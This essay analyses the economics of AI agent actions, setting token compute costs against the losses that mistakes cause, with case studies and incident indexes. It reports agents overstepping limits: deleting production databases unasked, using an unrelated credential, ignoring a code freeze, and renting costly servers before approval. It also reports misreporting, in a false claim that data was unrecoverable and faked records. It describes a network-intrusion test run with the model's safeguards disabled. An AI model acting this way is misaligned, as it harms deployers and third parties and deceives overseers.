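# Cheap to Run, Costly When Wrong: The Economics of AI Agent Actions

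## What an agent's action costs to run and what it can cost when it goes wrong

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions through other software, with limited human supervision. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes agents as systems that "perceive, reason, and act" for the people or firms behind them. A chatbot can explain how to return a pair of shoes, while an agent can find the order, approve the refund, book the courier and email the customer. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) add that the user gives only a general instruction, and the agent plans and carries out the work, including any dealings with other parties.

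An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers connect the model to tools, such as a web browser, a company database, a payment system or a command line, so that its text can have effects outside the program. The model acts by writing a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and what to do with it. Other software carries out the call and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing the next call. The effect of a call depends on the agent's permissions, meaning the accounts, passwords and access rights that the deployer (the firm or person who puts the agent to work) has given it. For example, a call to delete a table of customer records fails if the agent has a read-only password but succeeds if it has an administrator's password.

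Every action an agent takes has two largely unrelated costs. The compute cost is the cost of having the agent choose and carry out the action, mainly the fee for using the model. The consequence cost is the loss the action causes to anyone, such as from records that must be rebuilt, orders sent to the wrong place, or a customer's leaked data. For most actions the consequence cost is zero, but nobody knows beforehand which will be the exceptions. The useful figure is therefore the expected loss, which is the probability of a harmful outcome multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose an agent tidying a database takes an action that costs six cents to run and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting the wrong table. If losing the table would cost $500,000, the action's expected loss is $50.

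The deployer may not bear all of that $50. The share of loss borne is the fraction of the consequence cost that falls on the party who decided to deploy the agent. If *c* is the compute cost, *p* the probability of harm, *L* the loss and *s* the share borne, the action's expected cost is *c* + *pL* for everyone together and *c* + *spL* for the deployer. With *s* at 0.4, these are $50.06 and $20.06. The other $30 falls on customers, trading partners or other people. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. Shahidi and colleagues give a mild example. Agents make it almost free to send a job application with a tailored cover letter, so applicants send many more of them, and employers pay for the extra screening. Cheap actions can push costs onto other people even when each agent works properly and does what its user wanted.

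### How the compute cost adds up

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Tokens the model reads (input) cost less than tokens it writes (output). Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

An agent reads far more than it writes. The model keeps no memory between calls, so at every step the software resends the instructions, the tool descriptions, and every earlier call and result. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software issues, four times each, and found that most of the cost came from input rather than output. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, examined 3.1 million agent calls by engineers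 at the software company JetBrains and found that the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

Caching reduces this cost because the provider stores its processing of text the model has already seen and charges less for reading that text again. For Fable 5.2, cached reads cost $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the ordinary input price. Writing new text to the cache costs somewhat more than ordinary input. On Anthropic's rate card for the preceding 5.1 generation, that price is 1.25 times the input price, and the same ratio would give $10 per million tokens for Fable 5.2.

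In this example, an agent midway through a task has 100,000 tokens of history in the cache. Its last message and the result of its last tool call add 2,000 new tokens. It then writes 500 tokens, some of them reasoning and the rest a command. The table shows the cost of this step for Fable 5.2 and for Claude Opus 4.1, which shared the top price on Anthropic's list in late 2025.

| Part of the step | Tokens | Fable 5.2, late 2026 | Opus 4.1, late 2025 |
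|---|---|---|---|
| History, read again from the cache | 100,000 | $0.02 | $0.15 |
| New text, added to the cache | 2,000 | $0.02 | $0.0375 |
| The model's own output | 500 | $0.02 | $0.0375 |
| Total | | $0.06 | $0.225 |

The step costs six cents if the cache is fresh. Anthropic's default cache lasts five minutes, and without any cached history the same step would cost about 84 cents at the full input price.

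A task is a series of such steps, and the history grows with each one. If the agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files and adds 2,000 at each step, a task of 80 steps costs about $4.93. A task of 160 steps costs about $12.24, two and a half times as much for twice as many steps. The cost more than doubles because the agent re-reads the whole history at every step, and the cost of re-reading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

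Deployers also pay for failed attempts. If half of all attempts fail and the deployer repeats the task until one succeeds, the average cost of a finished task doubles to nearly $10. That figure is probably too low, because Bai and colleagues found that models used more tokens on the problems all of them failed than on the problems all of them solved. They often kept reopening and re-editing the same files when they might have stopped. Costs also vary between runs of an identical task. The most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another. When the researchers asked the models to estimate their own token use in advance, the estimates were usually too low and correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best. So a deployer can't forecast even the running costs with much precision.

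Some tools have their own fees. Anthropic's pricing documentation from late 2025 listed web searches at $10 per thousand, or one cent each, and running code at five cents per session-hour. Fetching a web page cost nothing beyond the charge for its tokens. The same documentation estimated that planning and executing a typical agent action cost about 4.5 cents, close to the six cents above.

Parallel work multiplies the cost most. A lead agent can split a job among sub-agents, each with its own history and its own bill, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand of them. A thousand sub-agents that each ran the 80-step task would take 80,000 actions and cost about $4,930. A firm that did this every working day would spend more than $1.2 million a year. People often call the cost of an agent's work "near-zero", which is fair for a single action but wrong for the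 whole deployment, even before counting any servers the agents start. Those servers are billed separately, and their cost can also grow out of control.

### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median token price fell from about $30 per million in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. Input prices in its dataset range from one cent to $150 per million tokens, however, and prices for flagship models have followed a different path from those for economy models. Firms that want an agent to work unattended for hours tend to want a model near the top of the market. Prices there have also fallen, but by less. Anthropic, for example, cut its input price from $10 to $8 per million tokens between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

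For agents, the price of re-reading cached text matters more than the headline input price, because most of what an agent reads is text it has already read. Between Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.2, the input price fell by a little under half, while the cached price fell from $1.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. With the same token counts, the 80-step task would have cost about $18 on Opus 4.1, compared with $4.93 a year later.

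Token counts have risen. Bai and colleagues found that an agent fixing a software issue used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, so a firm that moves its engineers from chatbots to agents can lose the savings from years of price cuts. The best models also tend to generate longer reasoning. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cost of running the top-scoring model on three standard tests and found that it rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price per token fell. In the paper's example, if prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times more computing, running the new top-scoring model costs ten times more than running the previous one.

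A deployer's bill is the price per token, times the tokens in each action, times the number of actions, so it can grow even as the price per token falls. In the table, the cost of an action falls from 22.5 cents to 6 cents. If the deployer responds by having its agents take ten times as many actions, its bill rises to about 2.7 times what it was.

Agarwal and colleagues note that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. They also cite a study of a company that ordered its engineers to double their merged code changes. The engineers did so, but the company's AI spending rose at least twentyfold. The researchers themselves followed 404 engineers at JetBrains for five weeks. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens, they made only about 10% more commits (saved code changes). Newer models may be part of the reason. Engineers used 45% more tokens in a week spent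 wholly on a newly released frontier model than in a week without it, for the same number of commits.

Not all of this is waste, because commits leave out a good deal of work. Technical staff at JetBrains reported in nearly nine of ten evaluations that they had used their coding agent that week for something other than writing code. In 58% of evaluations, they said the agent had let them finish tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Because the engineers chose how much to use the agents, none of these figures shows what the spending caused. But we would expect people to take on more of the work they would otherwise skip when actions become cheaper, and this matters here because every additional action carries its own chance of going wrong.

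### What the slow worker used to limit

The compute cost still looks small next to wages. In the JetBrains study, the engineers' time, which the token counts leave out, was the larger cost. An agent's speed can widen the gap. In an April 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved one software-analysis task in 10 minutes 22 seconds, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. The institute estimated that a human expert might need about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long.

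A clerk who earns $60 an hour and takes three minutes to change a customer's account costs $3 in wages per change, fifty times the six cents in the table. Wages and working speed also limit the number of errors, though nobody designed them to. At 20 changes an hour, a clerk who gets 1 in 100 wrong makes one mistake every five hours, which gives the clerk, colleagues and customers time to notice.

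An agent doing the same job might make a change every five seconds and be ten times more reliable, with an error in 1 of every 1,000 changes. It would make 720 changes an hour and a mistake about every 83 minutes. If the mistakes are equally bad, it would do more than three times as much damage per hour as the clerk, despite being far safer per change. A thousand such agents in parallel would make 720 mistakes an hour. These figures are invented, but an agent makes more mistakes per hour than the clerk whenever its speed rises by a larger factor than its error rate falls. To match the clerk's mistakes per hour, a single agent working 36 times as fast would have to be 36 times as reliable.

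Mistakes per hour is an unfair measure when the agent's extra work is worth having and the losses are small and separate, because the agent also gets 36 times as much done. The measure is more reasonable when an error can spread before anyone looks, or when much of the extra work was barely worth doing. Shahidi and colleagues observe that AI agents are limited by computing power rather than time, and that they can persist through repeated failures far more cheaply than people can. This persistence helps when an agent is searching for a cheap flight, but it also leads an agent that has misunderstood the task to take more wrong actions, without the fatigue or wages that would limit a human employee.

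### A network compromise for $168

A recent security test shows how little it can cost to run an agent on a task with large potential consequences. On December 1, 2026, the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, built as the institute's hardest test of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs with no human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest run, which much of the coverage led with, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

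How to interpret the figure depends heavily on the test conditions. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the versions the public can use. The network had no deliberately planted way in, which made the test harder than the institute's earlier ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists conditions that made it easier: automated defences were running but no security team was watching or responding, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so it offered fewer ways in but less to search through. The models had no internet access.

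The test measured only the cost of computing. It caused no actual losses, and the institute did not estimate what a real company in that position would lose. Still, the loss would probably far exceed the computing cost, even if the test greatly understated that cost. If a defended, full-sized network took a hundred times as much computing, the bill would be $16,800, which would be minor next to the theft of research from a company whose business depends on it. This calculation doesn't show whether the attempt would succeed against people actively defending the network.

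This case also differs from the mistaken database deletion because the person running the model wants to cause the harm. An attacker who avoids being caught bears none of the victim's loss, so the only cost that affects the decision is the $168.

### What the usage price leaves out

These prices don't depend on what an action does. According to Anthropic's documentation, a request that uses tools is billed for its input and output tokens, plus a usage fee for certain tools that run on the company's own servers. The commands to read a file and to delete it are about equally long. If anything, reading costs more, because a 10-kilobyte page comes back as roughly 2,500 tokens of new text, about 2.5 cents at the Fable 5.2 rates, while a deletion returns a line of confirmation or nothing. When an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company, the deletion itself would have cost little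 to run.

Providers vary their prices to reflect their own costs or the customer's convenience. Anthropic charges double for a faster mode of Fable 5.2 and 10% extra to keep processing inside the United States, and its rate card for the 5.1 generation lists a 50% discount for work that can wait. A provider would struggle to price the harm a tool call might do, because it generally cannot see what the call will do on the customer's systems or whether a backup exists.

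Shahidi and colleagues point out that human intermediaries, by contrast, commonly take a percentage of the transaction, which ties their pay to the stakes, at least as measured by the sum changing hands. They suggest that AI prices could also come to rise with the stakes, if better decisions need more computing and users buy more of it for important matters. Handling a large transaction carefully would then cost more. A careless deletion would still cost only a few cents to run, because a user who did not realise the stakes were high would have no reason to pay for more computing.

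Prices often leave out potential harm, and that isn't a flaw in itself. Electricity, for example, costs the same whether it runs a lamp or starts a fire. This works tolerably when the person who decides also bears the loss, because that person has a reason to take the expected loss into account. In the database example, a deployer who bears the whole loss should treat the six-cent action as costing $50.06. For a deployer who bears 40% of the loss, the figure is $20.06, and one who bears none of it has only the six cents to consider.

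## What makes a cheap action destructive: the record of agent failures

The same command can delete a test file or a company's customer database, and the loss depends mostly on the system that receives it. A wrong edit takes a few minutes to undo if the system keeps old versions, whereas money sent to a stranger's account may never come back. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the number of systems, records or people that one action can affect. The agent's permissions limit the blast radius, but a deployer may grant far more access than the task needs, sometimes without knowing it.

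People can stop a destructive action only if they notice it in time, so fast actions are harder to stop. Backups help only if they survive whatever destroyed the original, so a copy kept in the same place gives little protection.

The expected loss from a mistaken deletion depends on the backup. If the chance of the mistake is *p*, the disruption costs *D*, and there is a chance *q* that nobody can restore data worth *V*, the expected loss is *p*(*D* + *qV*). In the earlier example, an agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting a table worth $500,000. Suppose the deletion also causes a disruption that costs $10,000. If the firm keeps a backup elsewhere that fails one time in a hundred, the expected loss is $1.50. If the backup sits beside the original and disappears with it, the expected loss is $51, even though the agent is equally reliable.

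A larger blast radius raises both *D* and *V*. A delay before a deletion takes effect lowers *q*, because it gives someone time to cancel it.

### PocketOS: nine seconds and a misplaced token

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of its database deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It came across a login credential that didn't match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.

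To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also gave authority over everything else in the account. The agent used the token to send a single call that deleted the volume in nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. The volume held both the live database that PocketOS's customers depended on and Railway's backups of the volume.

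When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of some details because they came from the chatbot itself. A model generates its account of its own reasons after the event, and that account can be wrong. However, Railway has confirmed the deletion call and its effect, so the main facts don't depend on the agent's explanation.

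The newest backup Crane could access was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and expected the billing records to take weeks to sort out.

The data had survived. Railway explains in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that by Monday 27 April, Crane had announced that Railway had recovered the data. In the formula, *V* was never lost and the whole loss was *D*, but PocketOS had to act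 for about three days as if the data were gone.

Crane and Railway disagree about the permissions. Crane complains that every Railway token carries full authority. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, some limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the loss, as would a delay before deletion. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

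Nobody has published a figure for the loss. PocketOS lost staff time, and Railway did the recovery work. The rental firms also spent a weekend on emergency work, which was an externality because they had no say in how PocketOS used its agent. Crane contacted lawyers, but the published accounts mention no compensation.

### Replit: an instruction that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He was "vibe coding", or describing what he wanted in ordinary language and letting the agent write the code. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. SaaStr says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit's software had no way to enforce it.

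After some database queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It could do so because the app used one database for both testing and live data, although SaaStr had assumed there were two.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. In a post of 19 July, preserved in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. Replit had already documented that a rollback covers database changes, as The Stack (2025) pointed out. SaaStr says the false answer nearly prevented the recovery. Here and in the PocketOS case, a good copy existed, but the people who needed it had reason to believe it didn't. So the chance of a permanent loss depends partly on whether someone knows about the backup and checks it, and an agent that has just made a mistake is a poor source of advice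 about backups.

Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* reports that the agent also created a database of 4,000 fictional people. Invented records can do damage for longer than a deletion because users may mistake them for real ones.

Lemkin had put more than 100 hours into the project. CPO Magazine reports that about a week of work cost him an extra $607 in usage charges, including $200 in one day. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a refund "for the trouble", NDTV (2025) reported, but the amount isn't public. According to Fortune (2025), Masad also announced automatic separation of test and live databases, and a planning mode that lets the agent discuss changes without making them. The separation removes the permission that made the deletion possible, so it would protect the live data even if an agent ignored eleven warnings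 again.

### The AWS outage and the argument over its cause

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system behind Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed. The exact instruction isn't public. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers, contrary to normal practice, had not required a second person's approval. One senior employee described this outage and an earlier one as small but "entirely foreseeable".

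Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

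The two accounts differ more on what to call the cause than on what happened, since Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. The access controls determined how much damage an action could do, and the agent chose the action that did it. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, addresses the access and would also help against human mistakes.

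Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rates with or without them, so it is unclear how often a human engineer with the same access would have chosen to delete a live environment. Ordinary failures can be worse. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 took many customers' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT, and the Financial Times described the two AI-related disruptions as nowhere near as severe.

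The second disruption is harder to assess. Amazon first told the newspaper that this disruption was also user error and had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the event stayed within systems that AWS customers don't use. In the December outage, AWS had to restore the service and customers in the region went without their cost data for up to 13 hours, but nobody has estimated what either cost.

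#### Amazon's retail outages

Later coverage often links the Cost Explorer case to a run of outages on Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. An internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a "trend of incidents", according to a Financial Times account carried in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Roytburg reports that someone deleted the note's reference to AI before the meeting it was prepared for.

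Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in this version, and the deleted phrase suggests that at least some of its staff saw a wider pattern. But a phrase in a briefing note doesn't establish the cause of any particular outage, and Amazon's statement doesn't identify which one involved the tool. The six-hour outage therefore can't safely count as an AI failure. Even the incident that Amazon acknowledges doesn't show what an agent does with its own permissions, because a person took the action on the tool's advice.

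### The television season

The most recent case is the least documented. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) summarises a report by the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* about the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige*. The newspaper's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of the whole season weeks before its premiere on 22 November 2026. The agent's instruction and exact permissions are not public.

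The channel, TV4, disputes the agent's role. It first spoke of a technical breakdown, but its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later blamed the "human factor" and said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting independently. Her statement doesn't rule out a person using an AI tool, so the agent's role remains unsettled.

There is less dispute about why the loss was so large. Lindqvist said the main problem was a backup that didn't work. The raw footage survives, but the editing, reportedly a year's work, is permanently lost. Mastiff now has to recut the season from scratch, with hundreds of people reportedly involved, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027. How the two companies will divide the cost isn't public. If an agent did delete the files, a working backup would have limited the damage to a delay of perhaps hours or days.

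### The size of the losses next to the compute cost

None of the four cases has published figures for both the dollar value of the loss and the compute cost of the action that caused it, but three have enough published detail for a rough comparison. The table assumes that labour costs $60 an hour, the clerk's wage in the earlier example. It compares each loss with the cost of one action (six cents) and of a whole 80-step task ($4.93), since an agent may work for some time before it makes its mistake.

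| Case | Labour assumed | Cost | Multiple of one action | Multiple of a whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The founder's Saturday, 8 hours | $480 | 8,000 | about 97 |
| Replit, had the rollback failed | Ten minutes to rebuild each executive record | $12,060 | about 200,000 | about 2,400 |
| Television season | 100 people for one 40-hour week | $240,000 | 4 million | about 49,000 |

The PocketOS figure is much too low because it leaves out everyone except Crane. The Replit figure is for a loss that SaaStr avoided. Even without the company profiles, it is about 20 times Lemkin's extra usage charges for the week, which are the only actual bill in any of these cases. The television figure is based on the low end of "hundreds of people" and a guess at their hours. The Cost Explorer outage has no row because the published details are too sparse for even a guess.

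An action's expected loss stays below its compute cost only if *p*, the chance of the mistake, is less than one divided by the multiple. That limit is 1 in 8,000 for a loss of $480 and 1 in 4 million for the television season, so an agent that deleted the season once in every million actions would have an expected loss four times its compute cost. These multiples come only from actions that went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate *p* for real agents or to conclude that agents are a bad bargain.

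### Counting failures without counting successes

The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* describes 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products for controlling agents, so it gains when customers worry about them, but together the cases are still good evidence that such damage goes beyond a handful of famous stories. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of actions that did no harm. The rate would be about 1 in 5,300 if the 188 cases came from a million actions, and about 1 in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. A billion is at least plausible, given that the JetBrains study alone covered 3.1 million agent calls at one company.

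Public cases are also unrepresentative, and probably make the typical failure look more severe than it is. An agent that deletes a database and then writes an apology makes a better story than one that gets a few hundred invoices slightly wrong, and the people affected by a deletion notice it sooner. Firms also have good reasons to keep their failures private. The Cost Explorer outage became public about two months later, and only because employees talked to reporters. The true number of failures is almost certainly higher than the public count.

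Retelling an incident adds new errors. Docker, which sells software for isolating agents, quotes, without a source, the exact prompt that the AWS engineer supposedly gave Kiro. It also attributes two of Amazon's March retail outages to AI-written code, which Amazon denies, and puts the lost orders in the larger one at 6.3 million. Accepting that account would add an enormous loss to the record of AI failures on weak evidence. The AI Incident Database's page on the Cost Explorer outage includes a blog post, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), that draws broad lessons from events its author shows no sign of having investigated first-hand.

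### An index of incidents and usage

The most careful public attempt to measure incidents relative to usage is an appendix by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents. They wanted a rate, like road deaths per mile driven, but the available data did not allow one. Instead, they asked whether incidents grew faster or slower than usage between 2023 and 2025.

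They built one index for each. The incident index averages four series:

- incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI
- a combined series from OpenAI's disclosures, such as content it removed and material it reported to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation
- a similar series from Anthropic, which includes banned accounts
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI, of which they found 173 filed in the three years

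The usage index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the number of tokens AI providers processed, and business spending on access to models. The spending series counts twice, to offset the weight of consumer use in the others. The researchers set each series to 1 in 2023, where data existed, and then averaged them.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level. To check whether one source was driving the result, the researchers recalculated the ratio leaving out every possible single series or pair of series. It fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left only the two companies' disclosures in the incident index, and those have very little data for 2023.

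This is reasonable evidence that publicly visible incidents have grown more slowly than AI use. It is much weaker evidence that agents have become safer, for reasons that Trout and colleagues mostly acknowledge. There are only three annual data points. Media attention affects which incents enter the database, and they suspect that the larger bias is growing under-reporting, which would exaggerate the fall in the ratio. The company figures rise when a company gets better at detecting abuse, and they include harms that the company prevented, which would have the opposite effect. The lawsuit figures count allegations. Businesses seldom disclose their own failures, so the index provides little evidence about the settings in which most agents work.

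One comparison in the appendix avoids some of the mixing because both of its series come from OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2025, the company's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about an eighth. The researchers suggest that better detection may be hiding a larger improvement. That may be right, but the data aren't enough to distinguish a larger, hidden improvement from a small one.

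Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, so as people switch to agents, usage measured in tokens can grow much faster than the number of finished tasks or potentially harmful actions. Trout and colleagues make a related point about reasoning models, which use many more tokens for small gains in performance.

Even an accurate index would measure only how often things go wrong, not how much they cost. If the average loss per incident had grown more than about fivefold between 2023 and 2025, losses per unit of usage would have risen even though the ratio fell. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, and cite the move from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025, but a few extreme cases aren't enough to tell how the average loss changed.

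Firms that deploy agents could get better figures from their own logs, which can record harmless calls as well as harmful ones. They could work out how many irreversible actions their agents took, how many went wrong and what each mistake cost. The public accounts of PocketOS, Replit, AWS and the television season don't include these figures.

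## When the damage is the bill: runaway cloud spending

Cloud providers rent out servers, storage and AI models and charge by use, so an agent with access to a cloud account can do damage just by spending. This loss is unusually easy to measure because it appears on the provider's invoice. The deployer bears all of it, at least at first. A share of loss borne of 1 gives the deployer the strongest possible reason to prevent runaway bills, but such bills are not rare, so that incentive is not enough.

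Runaway bills may be rarer than other failures. Among 137 agent incidents that did real damage, Cyera counts 10 with financial harm in its chart but 19 in its text, compared with more than 60 deletions. The financial incidents include bad trades as well as runaway bills. However, runaway bills are probably less likely than deletions to become public, because a firm that wastes its own money has no customers to notify.

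### DN42: a $6,531 bill for a $5 job

DN42 is a private network on which hobbyists practise running the technology behind the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 opened a request on the site where volunteers handle registrations. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the message, whose author called itself a friendly AI agent. The agent's user wanted it to join DN42 and index the network. Its instructions didn't allow it to write code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to do the registration. The user had set a deadline for the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire.

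The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and to ask its user for permission to write code. The user agreed, and the agent filed a proper request the same day, with a plan to scan the network every hour.

Scans are fairly common on DN42, and many members don't mind them, but the proposed one was far larger. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance from Lan Tian's account, reports that the agent proposed to probe an entire block of addresses from five servers at a combined 100 gigabits per second and called this "unobtrusive". Members typically have connections of 0.1 to 1 gigabit per second, so the scan could have sent 100 to 1,000 times what one member's link can carry.

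No amount of spending could have made the plan work. The block contains about 2^120 addresses, or about 72 quadrillion slices of 2^64 addresses each. One member estimated that scanning a single slice at that speed would take on the order of a thousand years.

The agent rented the equipment before anyone approved the request. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes five machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection, plus load balancers, which spread traffic among servers, and functions that run code on demand. The agent created all this from a template, a file listing what AWS should set up, then applied the template repeatedly, duplicating everything. Meanwhile, it urged the volunteers to hurry because its servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".

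Lan Tian writes that the volunteers reached "a silent consensus" to waste the agent's tokens and AWS resources. They had the agent calculate scanning times and build an opt-out procedure, and one pointed it to a fake blog full of random words.

The operator stopped the agent about a day after it started, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to their card. To account for the whole bill over 24 hours, the five original servers would have had to cost about $54 an hour each, many times what AWS charges for a machine of that size. The duplicates, the other services and the traffic probably made up most of it, but the published accounts don't itemise the charges. Strangers who wanted the bill to grow may therefore have caused some of it. If an agent can spend money and takes requests from the public, the public has some control over its deployer's bill.

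DN42 members estimated that a server rented for $5 a month could have done the job. They presumably meant indexing only the addresses in use, since no server could scan the whole block. The $6,531 would have paid for that server for about 109 years.

The agent's plans are better documented than its bill. Its messages were public, but we know about the bill from the operator, who was asking for money at the time. On 10 May, an email in the operator's name asked DN42's members for cryptocurrency donations to cover the $6,531.30, and they refused. The operator also reported that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894. One member had suspected a scam from the first message. Even so, a bill of this size is plausible for the equipment described, and the larger cases below don't depend on it.

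### An hour at a financial firm and five months at Amazon

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security business, describes a much faster case, which involved no attacker. Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services company, which the report doesn't name, had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour, which cost about $50,000.

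The average call cost about $3.33. If each call had cost six cents, like the ordinary agent step in the first section, 15,000 calls would have cost only $900. Either the model was reading very long texts without a cache (at Fable 5.2's input price, $3.33 buys about 417,000 tokens) or the calls went to some other expensive service. So a limit on the number of calls would have had to account for their price.

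The agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and its loop disrupted live transactions, so the total loss was larger than the bill. Customers may have borne some of the additional loss, though nobody has put a figure on it.

In a slower and larger case, Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on Claude for routine coding tasks, and nobody noticed for nearly five months (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon admits it accidentally shelled out $1.8 million for Claude*). That is about $12,000 a day, which would be startling at a small firm but can be easy to miss in the accounts of a company as large as Amazon.

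AWS's cost figures are at most about a day old, so late data can't explain a five-month delay, but somebody has to look at the figures. Briefly's *One bad click sent AWS bill into the stratosphere* describes a developer whose team had paid a steady $1,000 to $2,000 a month for years and had stopped checking its bills closely. He then accidentally switched off the automatic deletion of storage volumes, and the charges mounted. That was a human error, but a team with an agent that has worked reliably could stop checking in the same way.

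The people who run an agent at a large company also don't spend their own money on it. Amazon bore the $1.8 million, but its engineers didn't pay it from their salaries. The share of loss borne can be 1 for the firm and close to zero for the person who could have stopped the spending.

### Why the warning comes after the money has gone

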